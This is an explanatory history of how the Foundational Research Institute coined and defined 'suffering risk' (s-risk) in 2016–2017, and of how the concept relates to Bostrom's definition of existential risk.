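# How the Term "S-Risk" Was Coined and First Presented, 2016–2017

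## What did existential risk mean to effective altruists in 2016, and what was the Foundational Research Institute?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small research group, described the idea under that name in a September 2016 essay, and Max Daniel presented it for the institute at a conference in Boston in June 2017. The group has been called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) since 2020.

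FRI belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Much of this work focused on fighting poverty. According to *Our plans for 2017*, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that ran FRI as one of its projects, raised $586,400 for charities between January and September 2016. Of that, $409,550 was for projects on global poverty and $82,450 was for AI safety. But part of the movement worked on the long-term future, where discussion centered on existential risk.

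### Bostrom's definition

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined it as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The definition has two halves. The first is extinction, and it covers any successors of humanity as well as humanity itself. The second covers futures in which intelligent life survives but loses, for good, most of what it could have become. Bostrom sorted the possibilities into four classes:

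- Bangs are relatively sudden extinctions, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically highly enhanced beings.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity does arise, but it is an extremely narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.

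Only the bangs are extinction in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's examples of them include nuclear war, an engineered virus, and a badly programmed superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The other three classes belong to the second half of the definition. Suffering does not appear in any of the four descriptions. It is unclear from the 2002 wording whether a future full of suffering counts as "curtailed potential", and people disputed this once FRI had a separate name for such futures.

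Bostrom arrived at the definition by sorting risks on a grid, with scope on one axis and severity on the other. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Severity, which Bostrom called "intensity" in 2002 but is now usually called "severity", is how badly the risk would affect each member of that group, and it can be endurable or terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

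Terminal risks vary in scope. One person's death is a personal risk, a genocide that annihilates a people is a local one, and the end of humankind is global. Global risks also vary in severity. A worldwide recession is endurable because people recover from it or find ways to cope, while a nuclear war that permanently destroyed civilization would be terminal.

Bostrom's "terminal" category includes harms that people survive. His personal examples include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, and his local ones include permanent enslavement. These are small-scale versions of curtailed potential, because the victims live on with little chance of the sort of life they aspire to. A harm is endurable rather than terminal if recovery is possible. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be "extremely horrible" but still a global endurable risk, since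 humanity could eventually recover. The amount of suffering in an event therefore does not by itself determine whether it is endurable or terminal, and the grid has no category more severe than terminal.

Bostrom adds probability as a third dimension. He means subjective probability, the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom considers it a real existential risk at the time because nobody could yet rule it out. This standard is broad enough to include speculative scenarios about technologies that do not exist yet.

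Bostrom's arguments suggest why this appealed to people who wanted to do the most good. He argued that humanity cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, since there is no second try. Reducing them is a global public good, which markets may undersupply. The harm is multiplied further if one counts the welfare of future generations. He was also surprised by how little systematic work anyone had done on the subject.

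### Existential risk as another word for extinction

By 2016, people often left out the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which FRI (now the Center on Long-Term Risk) published that September, quotes the definition and, in the version last edited in August 2019, complains that people have often treated the term as interchangeable with "risks of extinction", "omitting any reference to the future's quality".

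A footnote gives two examples "out of many". One is the mission statement of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. On 9 September 2016, the statement described the centre's subject as "human extinction-level risks that may emerge from technological advances". The other is "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction", an article by the journalist Ross Andersen. Andersen reports Bostrom's view that society underestimates "human extinction risks", and in the next sentence refers to "these existential risks" as if the two phrases meant the same.

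Andersen's example is clear, but CSER's is a bit less so. The centre's name contains the wider term and its mission statement the narrower one. CSER's *About us* gives the founders' aim in 2012 as "ensuring that our own species has a long-term future", which also sounds like survival. But when asked for a definition in an undated interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, started with threats that might wipe out humanity and then added an alternative. So at least some people at CSER may have used extinction as shorthand while knowing that the concept was wider. Both examples are also texts for the general public, so they are better evidence of how the term sounded to outsiders than of how effective altruists used it among themselves.

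Bostrom's paper itself contributed to the shorthand. Its subtitle, "Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards", puts extinction first and groups everything else under "related". The paper also discusses bangs first, as "the most obvious kind" of existential risk.

Using "existential risk" as shorthand for extinction mattered because it can make survival look like success. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay opens with the point that discussions of humanity's future often centre on two outcomes, extinction or a flourishing utopia, and so leave out the possibility that humanity survives but things go badly. Most of the essay's comparisons are with extinction risks, a narrower category than existential risks as Bostrom had defined them.

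### The Foundational Research Institute

The institute was then three years old and had been very small for most of that time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page dates the founding to July 2013 and records no expenses for that year, because volunteers did all the work. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a secondary chronology by Issa Rice, adds that on 11 July 2013 Brian Tomasik started a Facebook poll to name a new organization that would research future suffering.

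Tomasik, an American, studied computer science and then worked on search ranking at Microsoft, which he left in October 2013 to do research. He had been publishing essays about reducing suffering on his own website since 2006. In the résumé on that site, he says he co-founded FRI, raised its entire budget for 2015 and hired its first full-time employee. According to an older Center on Long-Term Risk team page, Jonas Vollmer also co-founded the group in 2013, and Lucius Caviola, a moral psychologist, co-founded both the group and its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF).

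EAF's two predecessors, the Swiss associations GBS Switzerland (the local chapter of a German organization) and Effective Altruism Switzerland, carried out FRI's activities in 2015. GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and funds to EAF only in November of that year, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved in December. Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* says the group started as a project of EAF, which simplifies this history somewhat. By the time of the September 2016 essay, FRI had been an EAF project for less than a year, although many of the same people had been involved with it for longer.

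FRI's funding grew quickly. It spent $28,422 in 2014 and, according to the accounts of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), 72,261 Swiss francs in 2015, or 6.5% of what EAF and its predecessors spent that year. For 2016, EAF gave FRI 438,622 francs, which was half of EAF's unrestricted donations and more than any other project got. With restricted gifts and other income, FRI received about 567,000 francs, nearly eight times what it had spent the year before. The term s-risk came out that year, the first in which FRI had substantial funding. EAF was expanding too. In 2016 it opened a headquarters in Berlin and grew from 13 to more than 25 full-time equivalent employees, most of whom were not involved with FRI. Its other projects were outreach for effective altruism, a political campaign group for animals called Sentience Politics, and Raising for Effective Giving, which collected donations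 mainly from poker players.

Only a few people at FRI matter for the history of the term. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote the September 2016 essay. A few weeks earlier, Gloor had published *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, the moral argument that the essay builds on. Kaj Sotala was at FRI by 2015, when he received one of the first AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Max Daniel gave the Boston talk. GBS Schweiz's *Brian Tomasik*, an author page with posts from 2015, lists Tomasik as FRI's director, while the later team pages list him as an advisor.

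When FRI opened a blog in June 2017, Daniel wrote in *Launching the FRI blog* that not every researcher agreed with every statement in the main website's articles, but that it was usually safe to assume the team's views clustered around the general picture in them. Blog posts, by contrast, could give one person's uncertain opinion that no colleague had checked. The September 2016 essay was a main-site article, so it is fair to read it as roughly the institute's position.

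The team was united by suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Many of these views leave room for other values, such as happiness or equality. Negative utilitarianism is a stricter view in this family, with the sole aim of minimizing total suffering.

FRI publicly committed itself to the family of suffering-focused views. The September 2016 essay is addressed to "many value systems", including ones where reducing suffering is only one strong concern among several. FRI's plans for 2017 included research on suffering-focused ethics under moral uncertainty and empirical studies of how common suffering-focused intuitions are. CLR's current statement of values, from 2026, takes a similar position. Its primary focus is reducing involuntary suffering in humans, animals and possible artificial minds, and it holds that large amounts of happiness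 cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. It also professes value pluralism and a strong focus on cooperation. This recent text does not establish what anyone believed in 2016, but FRI's interest in cooperation goes back at least to its plans for 2017, which mention collaboration with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, and with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Both were central to work on existential risk.

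The institute adopted the new term gradually. EAF's plans for 2017 refer to "suffering-focused AI safety", meaning attempts to prevent the AI scenarios with the most suffering, and do not use the word "s-risk". That January, the *EA Newsletter* (2017) announced three new FRI articles, none with the term in its title: *Why Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, *Backup Utility Functions* and *Value Lexicality*. By June, Daniel (2017) was telling his audience in *S-risks* that reducing s-risks was the institute's main focus.

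FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for what the group did. The group had also moved to London, and the United Kingdom restricts use of the word "institute". The staff considered putting "suffering" in the new name but decided against it because academics and others outside effective altruism tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. At the end of 2021 CLR moved into an independent British charity, and EAF ceased operations in 2025.

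The web page for the 2016 essay gives August 2019 as the date of its last edit. But it describes "the Center on Long-Term Risk" as the only organization with astronomical suffering as its main focus, and the group did not announce its new name until seven months after that date. Somebody must have changed at least the name later, so the page is not an exact record of the 2019 text, let alone of the version readers saw in September 2016.

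## Who coined the term "s-risk", and when?

The idea, the phrase and the abbreviation have separate histories. Brian Tomasik described futures full of suffering in 2011, and by the end of 2012 he was writing about "astronomical amounts" of it. The phrase "risks of astronomical suffering" is nearly identical to the title of his essay "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering". The earliest known use of "s-risk" is in an essay that David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published in September 2016, but it is unclear whether one of them or a colleague at FRI coined it.

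### Tomasik's essays

In December 2011 Robert Wiblin, another effective altruist, asked for examples of futures that would involve a lot of suffering. Tomasik answered on a web forum for utilitarians with a short list dated 13 December. Humans might fill other planets with "Darwinian agony" by taking wild animals there. They might run computer simulations detailed enough to contain minds that feel, including simulated torture chambers and death camps. Or an advanced AI might depend on "suffering subroutines", simple learning programs, run in vast numbers, that work enough like the pain systems in our brains to suffer themselves. Tomasik got the idea of suffering subroutines from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, and FRI's later papers kept the term. Tomasik offered the list to "jump-start the imagination" and did not claim these were the most probable futures.

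The word "astronomical" appears once in the list, where it describes computing power. Tomasik applied it to suffering a year later, in a passage of the same post dated 5 December 2012. He warned that if humans survive, they may well create forces with alien values that could cause "astronomical amounts of suffering", so reducing extinction risk might be bad. He also wrote that, because the second half of Bostrom's definition covers curtailed potential, "my goal is also to reduce existential risk", though by improving the future rather than by making extinction less likely. Seven months before FRI existed, Tomasik, its co-founder, was already describing his work in Bostrom's terms, but he had not yet named the bad futures he wanted to prevent.

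Tomasik turned the post into a longer essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), which FRI later hosted. The essay has been given at least five different dates. Althaus and Gloor cite it as a 2013 work, and others cite it as 2019. One online bibliography lists it twice, as Tomasik (2015) with the date 9 April 2015 and as Tomasik (2011) with the date 16 August 2023. According to the essay's own date line, Tomasik first wrote it in December 2011, made major updates in December 2012, March 2013 and October 2013, and last changed it on 2 July 2019. The 2015 and 2023 dates don't match any of these and may only record when somebody uploaded or catalogued a copy.

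The best short answer is therefore 2011, the date of the first draft. The forum post had a different title, and Tomasik kept revising the content. In March 2013 he put the probability that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 75%, and in the current essay he puts it at about 70%. He also changed the "trillions upon trillions" of simulated learners in the 2011 list to "decillions".

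Tomasik's attitude toward people working on extinction risk changed more than his numerical estimates did. In the essay, he still expects space colonization to increase total suffering, but he argues that suffering reducers should not try to stop it and should instead let others pursue their "spacefaring dreams" in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. He credits Shulman with the suggestion and says he resisted it at first.

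The current version of the essay contains neither "s-risk" nor "suffering risk", although Tomasik was still editing it in July 2019, when FRI had been using "s-risk" for nearly three years. This is weak evidence that he did not coin the abbreviation, since people often make only small corrections to old essays.

Tomasik's essay also treats risk differently. Its title includes the word "risks", but he thinks suffering will probably increase if anyone colonizes space. Althaus and Gloor treated the risk as an event that might or might not occur, which is closer to how people talk about a nuclear war or an engineered virus.

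### FRI's vocabulary in mid-2016

The institute's writers had no settled name for these futures in the months before the September essay. Gloor (2016) wrote of "risks of astronomical disvalue" in the abstract of *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a report on how to make failures of AI less terrible. Philosophers use "disvalue" for anything bad, so the phrase covers more than suffering. In a later list of research questions, Gloor asks whether corrigibility (making an AI accept correction from its operators) would reduce "risks of astronomical suffering". The report never uses "s-risk" or "suffering risk".

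This report is better evidence than FRI's web essays because it is a PDF that still carries the institute's old name and address. Its cover date is June 2016, but it links to a blog post of 8 July, so Gloor must have finished this version in July or later. It also links to the section on suffering subroutines in Tomasik's essay, with a URL that includes the words *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, so the essay had its present title by the time Gloor finished this version.

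In the acknowledgements, Gloor writes that Tomasik provided the report's central idea, that Max Daniel and Caspar Oesterheld contributed to the ideas and scenarios, and that Althaus and Kaj Sotala were among those who gave feedback and edits. Everyone who wrote FRI's main texts on s-risks over the next year or so was among these people. If the institute had been using the abbreviation regularly, one of them would probably have suggested it, and it would have replaced four words with one in the question about corrigibility. So FRI probably adopted "s-risk" between July and September 2016. This is an argument from silence, and somebody may already have been using the word in conversation.

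Other phrases remained in use. In *Our Mission*, an old, undated version of FRI's mission page, Gloor described the institute's aim as avoiding "risks of dystopian futures".

### The first appearance of "s-risk"

The September essay is the earliest known text containing the abbreviation. The Center on Long-Term Risk page gives only the month of first publication, but in one footnote Althaus and Gloor cite a website they accessed on 9 September, so they were probably still working on the essay that day. Some later citations give 14 September, which is consistent with the footnote.

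In the summary, Althaus and Gloor introduce "suffering risks" and "s-risks" as short names for the same thing. A few lines later, they shorten "existential risk" to "x-risk". "S-risk" plainly follows the same pattern, although they do not say so.

A month later, on 14 October 2016, a user called ignoranceprior linked to the essay on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, under the title "Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-Risks): A Neglected Global Priority". Apart from "S-Risks", the title closely matches the essay's. The post is separate from FRI's own website, so it confirms that the term was in use by mid-October 2016, whatever changes FRI later made to the essay. The poster could have picked up the term elsewhere, but the essay is much the most likely source.

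The essay is now called "A Neglected Priority", without "Global". It is hard to tell whether FRI dropped the word or the poster added it. LessWrong Wiki's *Suffering risk*, an old encyclopedia entry, also lists the essay as "A Neglected Global Priority". *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a later version of that entry, names ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish as its writers, so both uses of "Global" may come from the same person. The essay's web address, which a reader copied into a comment while FRI still had its old name, ends in "a neglected priority". Websites usually build such addresses from a page's first title, so it seems slightly more likely that the poster added the word.

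With "Global" in it, the title closely resembles that of Bostrom's well-known 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". The resemblance may be deliberate, but nobody involved is known to have said so, and "global priority" is a common phrase among effective altruists. If the person who posted the title added the word, the resemblance is evidence about one early reader, not about what FRI intended.

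No forum post, paper or talk from before September 2016 is known to use "s-risk". This is fairly good evidence that the term did not appear earlier in papers or public forums, which are easy to search, but poor evidence that it did not appear in Facebook groups or untranscribed talks. Tomasik had used a Facebook poll to choose FRI's name, so it would not be surprising if "s-risk" also first appeared in a Facebook thread.

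### The edited essay

All of this relies on a Center on Long-Term Risk web page that has changed since 2016, and not only in the institute's name. One sentence on the page cites Sotala and Gloor (2017), *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, for an overview of how the future could contain vast suffering. That sentence cannot be original, because the journal *Informatica* received the paper on 31 August 2017, almost a year after the essay came out.

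Somebody also changed the wording. In the page's current summary, space colonization may produce "cosmically significant amounts of suffering". An online bibliography's entry for the Center on Long-Term Risk essay has a nearly identical abstract, but with the phrase "astronomical quantities of suffering". That entry gives the year as 2019 but uses the institute's later name, so it dates from after the renaming. Either the compiler copied the abstract from an older file, or somebody rewrote the summary after the stated last edit of August 2019. Both versions have "suffering risks" and "s-risks" in the same place, which suggests that the term itself did not change.

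Somebody changed the definition of an s-risk in the same way, from suffering on an "astronomical scale" to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". This change has misled the institute's own writers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* quotes the newer wording but cites it as "Althaus and Gloor 2016", so a reader who trusted the citation would wrongly date that definition to 2016.

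The page for Daniel's 2017 talk has the same problem. It opens with the "cosmically significant" definition, so it looks as if he used that wording in Boston, but the first written version didn't include this opening paragraph. The author added one with a definition after a reader complained of having to scroll a very long way to find out what an s-risk was, and somebody later updated the wording to match the revised essay.

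An archived copy of the essay from September or October 2016 would settle most of these questions. Without one, other people's quotations from the time are the safest evidence of what Althaus and Gloor wrote.

### Who gets the credit

The most direct statement on the term's origin is in the essay's first footnote, where Althaus and Gloor refer to Tomasik as the person "who essentially coined the term". As his colleagues at FRI, they were well placed to know. But the footnote is undated, and they could have added it in a later edit.

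It is also unclear which term they mean. The footnote is attached to the words "suffering risks", not "s-risks", and cites Tomasik's essay, which in its current form contains neither. The essay is titled "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering", so "essentially" makes sense if they meant that they had shortened Tomasik's phrase. If he had invented "s-risk" itself, perhaps in conversation, an essay without the word would be an odd thing to cite.

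In 2017, a commenter on a LessWrong post about Daniel's talk instead credited the essay by Althaus and Gloor, pointing out that "the article that introduced the term" had already appeared on LessWrong in October 2016. The commenter was recalling where the term first appeared in public and did not claim to know who coined it. Someone in the same discussion noted that the concept was much older, giving Tomasik's 2011 forum post as an example. Someone also mentioned *Surface Detail*, Iain Banks's 2010 novel about a war over virtual hells, simulations built to punish the dead.

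These two credits conflict only if "the term" means the same thing in both. Tomasik has the better claim to the phrase and to bringing the scenarios together, though Shulman supplied at least one of them, while Althaus and Gloor have the better claim to putting "s-risk" into print. No one at FRI claimed to have invented the general idea that the future could be a hell.

In the same footnote, Althaus and Gloor note that Bostrom had used a third term, "hyper-existential catastrophe". They link to his use of it but give no title or date, so it is unclear whether his phrase is older than Tomasik's. The related term "hyperexistential risk" later became a name for outcomes worse than death on an astronomical scale. Bostrom's phrase is another label for similar futures, but "s-risk" does not come from it, since the "s" stands for "suffering", a word his phrase does not contain.

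## How was an s-risk first defined, and does it count as an existential risk?

Althaus and Gloor originally defined an s-risk by its amount of suffering alone. In 2017 Daniel, and then Sotala and Gloor, added that the suffering must be severe. A few years later the institute began comparing the suffering with what we should expect in the future rather than with Earth's past. These definitions don't determine whether s-risks are existential risks, which depends mostly on what "potential" means in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. People who wrote about s-risks gave different answers.

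### The wordings of 2016 and 2017

The essay's web page no longer has the original 2016 definition, so the best record is a quotation in *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017), dated 13 September 2017, a year after the essay. The FAQ gives the definition as "events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale", with the suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Tobias Baumann was in close contact with FRI but did not work there. The part about Earth appears word for word in Sotala and Gloor's journal article of December 2017, which makes it more likely that he quoted the definition accurately.

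By this definition an s-risk is an event, but strictly speaking a risk is the chance of an event. The 2017 definitions, in the written version of Daniel's talk and in Sotala and Gloor, are more accurate here because they begin with the same words as Bostrom's definition of existential risk, "One where an adverse outcome would". After that, the two s-risk definitions differ in one adjective. Sotala and Gloor write "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", and Daniel writes "a cosmic scale".

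Daniel's talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, used the slightly stricter phrase "severe involuntary suffering on a cosmic scale". The transcript has mishearings such as "Boston" for "Bostrom", so probably nobody has edited it to match the institute's later views.

| Definition | Kind of suffering | Scale | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus and Gloor, 2016, as quoted by Baumann | Any | Astronomical | All suffering on Earth so far |
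| Daniel, as spoken, June 2017 | Severe and involuntary | Cosmic | All suffering on Earth so far |
| Daniel, written version | Severe | Cosmic | All suffering on Earth so far |
| Sotala and Gloor, December 2017 | Severe | Astronomical | All suffering on Earth so far |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, revised | Any | "Cosmically significant" | Expected future suffering |

### A happy civilization with headaches

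In September 2022, Gloor imagined a "galaxy-wide utopia where people still suffer headaches every now and then", a case that distinguishes these wordings well. He was commenting on MichaelA's *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), a forum post on how such terms relate.

Under the 2016 wording, this utopia probably involves an s-risk. Suppose 10^35 people live in it and each has one headache. About 10^11 people have ever lived on Earth. If each of them suffered the equivalent of a million headaches, human history contains 10^17 headaches' worth of suffering. If animals suffered a trillion times as much as humans, Earth's total is about 10^29. The utopia contains a million times more suffering than that, even though almost nobody in it has anything to complain about. The figures for suffering are invented, but other figures would give the same result if the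 population were large enough.

This assumes that small pains add up. Sotala and Gloor mention a widespread view that small pains don't add up, or at least that no number of them is worse than an instant of torture. Someone who holds that view could deny that the headaches amount to suffering on an astronomical scale. The 2016 definition doesn't settle this because it has no rule for adding up suffering. It also doesn't specify which animals count. If insects can suffer, hundreds of millions of years of insect suffering make Earth's total much larger and the threshold much higher.

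The word "severe" excludes the headaches without requiring a theory of how to add them up. As a rough guide to severity, Daniel compared s-risks to factory farming, where he thought a battery hen's life was so bad that it would be better not to bring the hen into existence. The word "involuntary" doesn't exclude the headaches, since nobody chooses them, but it would exclude pain that people accept willingly, such as a marathon runner's.

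"Adverse outcome" is less clear. If the outcome is the whole future, a galaxy-wide utopia is hardly adverse and does not count. But the outcome could also be just the bad part of that future, and then the phrase excludes nothing. It doesn't exclude much in Bostrom's original sentence either, because the words after it determine which risks qualify.

"Cosmic" and "astronomical" probably mean the same thing here, because both definitions make the same comparison with Earth. In theory, "cosmic" could be stricter. Daniel said s-risks would affect a significant part of the universe, whereas an astronomical amount of suffering might fit into one solar system. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds.

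None of the 2017 additions limits how small a share of the population may be suffering. If one in ten billion of the utopia's inhabitants were tortured, there would be 10^25 victims, and this would be an s-risk under any of the wordings from 2016 and 2017, at least if "outcome" can mean a part of the future. Sotala and Gloor dealt with this by dividing suffering outcomes into three types:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some point experiences "hellish" suffering, and the population is so large that this fraction alone suffers many times more than everyone in Earth's history.
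- In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true when one counts everybody who will ever live, so that later happy generations never make up the balance.

A future can belong to more than one type. The utopia with 10^25 torture victims belongs only to the first, since happy people outnumber unhappy ones throughout. The two "net" types use a deliberately simple calculation that counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a life that never begins as 0. This ignores how happy or unhappy each life is, so a world where 51 people in 100 are slightly more sad than happy and the other 49 are blissful would count as a net suffering outcome, though few people would call it a hell.

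### Are s-risks a kind of existential risk?

In the edited version of their essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk site, Althaus and Gloor call Bostrom's definition of existential risk "unfortunate" because it lumps together events that lead to vast suffering and events that lead to extinction or failed potential. In doing so, they concede that at least some s-risks are existential risks as Bostrom defined them. They proposed using "existential risk" more narrowly from then on, for "mere" extinction or failed potential, and having a separate term for vast suffering.

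They also argued that some s-risks would not be existential risks anyway. Their example is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. At the estimated 10^25 minds per star, the unhappy beings would equal the population of one star in a civilization that fills ten billion. It is hard to say that this civilization has had its potential "drastically" curtailed.

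The example relies on a view about how suffering and happiness compare. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for how much happiness a person thinks it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If the happy lives are about as happy as the unhappy ones are unhappy, somebody with an exchange rate of ten billion to one would find this future balanced. Somebody with a higher rate, or who thinks happiness can never make up for extreme suffering, would prefer an empty universe. For such a person, the event has destroyed everything worth having in the future, so it seems much like an existential catastrophe.

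Althaus and Gloor partly acknowledge the difficulty in a footnote, where they grant that the event might be an existential risk in a "rather weak sense", since the future would be even better if those 10^25 individuals were happy too. But by that standard any avoidable unhappiness would curtail humanity's potential, and the word "drastically" in Bostrom's definition would make no difference.

In Boston, nine months after the essay, Daniel classified s-risks differently, calling them "a subclass of existential risk but a distinct subclass" from extinction risks. He agreed with the essay that people should not confuse s-risks with extinction, and his claim fits the essay's complaint that Bostrom's definition covers both. But if s-risks are a subclass, every s-risk is an existential risk, and the 10^25 example is an s-risk that is not. Daniel does not qualify his claim at this point in the transcript.

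In the written version, Daniel introduces the subclass claim with "The way I'd like to introduce them", then admits in parentheses that there may be s-risks that aren't existential risks, depending on how one understands curtailed potential. His example is a universe that is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. To regard this as humanity's full potential, one has to think that the happiness outweighs the suffering. Anyone who gives suffering just over three times the weight of happiness would reject that, so far more people would object to this future than to the one with 10^25 unhappy beings. According to a note, the passage was last updated in June 2019. Some form of it may have existed earlier, but it is not safe evidence of what Daniel thought in 2017.

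Baumann set out the disagreement more clearly than either text, in September 2017. He described two views. On one of them, a civilization can reach its potential while containing astronomical suffering, and might even find the suffering useful. Suffering subroutines, the simple programs that may be able to feel pain, could be doing work that the civilization depends on. S-risks and existential risks then overlap, and all four combinations are possible:

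| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **Not an existential risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

The other view is that "potential" depends on one's values. If the potential we care about is a utopia without suffering, any s-risk destroys it, so every s-risk is by definition an existential risk. In the table, suffering subroutines would move up into the same box as uncontrolled AI, leaving their original box empty. Baumann did not choose between the two views. Both are consistent with Bostrom's definition, which doesn't specify what the potential is for.

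I think the overlapping view is better for general use, because people can apply it without first agreeing on an exchange rate, or at least not on an exact one. Another reason, which Baumann doesn't give, is that Bostrom requires the loss to be permanent and none of the definitions of s-risk do. If a civilization spread over many galaxies tormented a vast number of minds for a century and then stopped for good, the suffering would be astronomical in scale. But humanity could recover, so in Bostrom's terms the episode would be endurable, like his example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Sotala and Gloor's astronomical and net suffering outcomes don't have to be permanent either, since they need to hold only "at some point in time". Only their pan-generational type rules out a later recovery that makes up for the suffering.

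Sotala and Gloor made a more limited claim than Daniel did. They wrote that futures with negative value would count as the worst category of existential risks, but that some value systems would not consider less severe suffering outcomes worse than extinction. On this account, some s-risks are existential risks of the worst kind, and it is an open question whether the rest are existential risks.

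MichaelA reached a similar position in 2020, using the philosopher Toby Ord's newer definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. MichaelA considers it a mistake to treat s-risks as either entirely distinct from existential risks or a subset of them, and draws the two as overlapping circles. MichaelA warns, however, that the diagram may be wrong for people with strongly suffering-focused ethics, for whom anything short of almost eradicating suffering might be an existential catastrophe. The subclass claim is therefore most plausible under values like FRI's and least plausible to people who think a large, mostly happy future is a success.

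### The wiki's table and hyperexistential risk

The wiki on LessWrong also has a two-by-two table, and it looks like Baumann's until one reads the labels. It sorts risks by whether they involve suffering and whether they involve extinction:

| | Extinction | No extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering** | A misaligned AI wipes out humans and simulates many suffering alien civilizations | A misaligned AI fills the universe with suffering |
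| **No suffering** | A misaligned AI wipes out humans | A misaligned AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth without making them suffer immensely |

All four boxes contain existential risks. The humans kept as pets survive, but they have lost their potential, which meets the second half of Bostrom's definition. The table has no box for a flourishing civilization that runs on suffering subroutines, because it is meant to divide up existential risks, not to settle whether some s-risks fall outside them. It clearly shows that extinction and suffering are separate questions, since an AI could kill everyone and then create new victims.

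In an early version, the entry's editors wrote that "many" s-risks could be considered a form of existential risk. In a later one, they stated more confidently that s-risks are an example of existential risk under Bostrom's original definition. They also changed their minds about a related term, hyperexistential risk, which they define as the risk of "fates worse than death" on an astronomical scale.

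The entry originally stated that not all s-risks were hyperexistential. Its counterexample was a universe tiled with mildly unhappy experiences, which would be an s-risk but very likely not a fate worse than death. Someone later added the word "intense" to the entry's definition of s-risks and replaced the unhappy experiences in the table with "experiences of severe suffering". Because these changes excluded mild suffering, the entry now states that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential. It describes as unclear whether all hyperexistential risks are s-risks. People might, for example, consider a fate worse than death because it is degrading rather than because it hurts.

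A fate "worse than death" need not be anything like torture, judging by a survey that Sotala and Gloor cite. A majority of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death, though most of them may have been judging conditions they had not experienced.

### The revised definition

The institute's revised definition refers to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering and drops the comparison with Earth. According to the edited essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk site, "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, so a one per cent chance of 1,000 units of suffering contributes ten units. The essay counts only "action-relevant" suffering, because the suffering we can influence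 may turn out to be tiny compared with the suffering we cannot.

This revision is dated 2019 on the essay's page, but it was probably made later. MichaelA notes that the institute repeated the old definition in December 2019, with a warning that it might soon change, and still gave the old wording as the typical one in July 2020. The comment that announced the new definition on one forum thread starts with "We at CLR", a name the group made public only in March 2020.

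The thread is under *Launching the EAF Fund*, a late November 2018 post by the Effective Altruism Foundation about a new fund for reducing s-risks from AI. The fund's mission was originally to address "worst-case risks (s-risks)". One commenter objected to equating worst-case risks with s-risks, and quoted the essay's example of a future with 10^35 happy and 10^25 unhappy individuals, which the commenter considered "a pretty amazing outcome, and not something which should be prevented". The commenter asked whether the fund's managers considered human extinction benign by comparison.

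One of the managers answered that he or she personally held such a view, but that a colleague did not and it would not affect the fund's decisions. The managers wanted to avoid actions that were slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. They changed the mission to "the worst s-risks". The manager also said they had already been considering a new definition, covering only the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the future's expected suffering.

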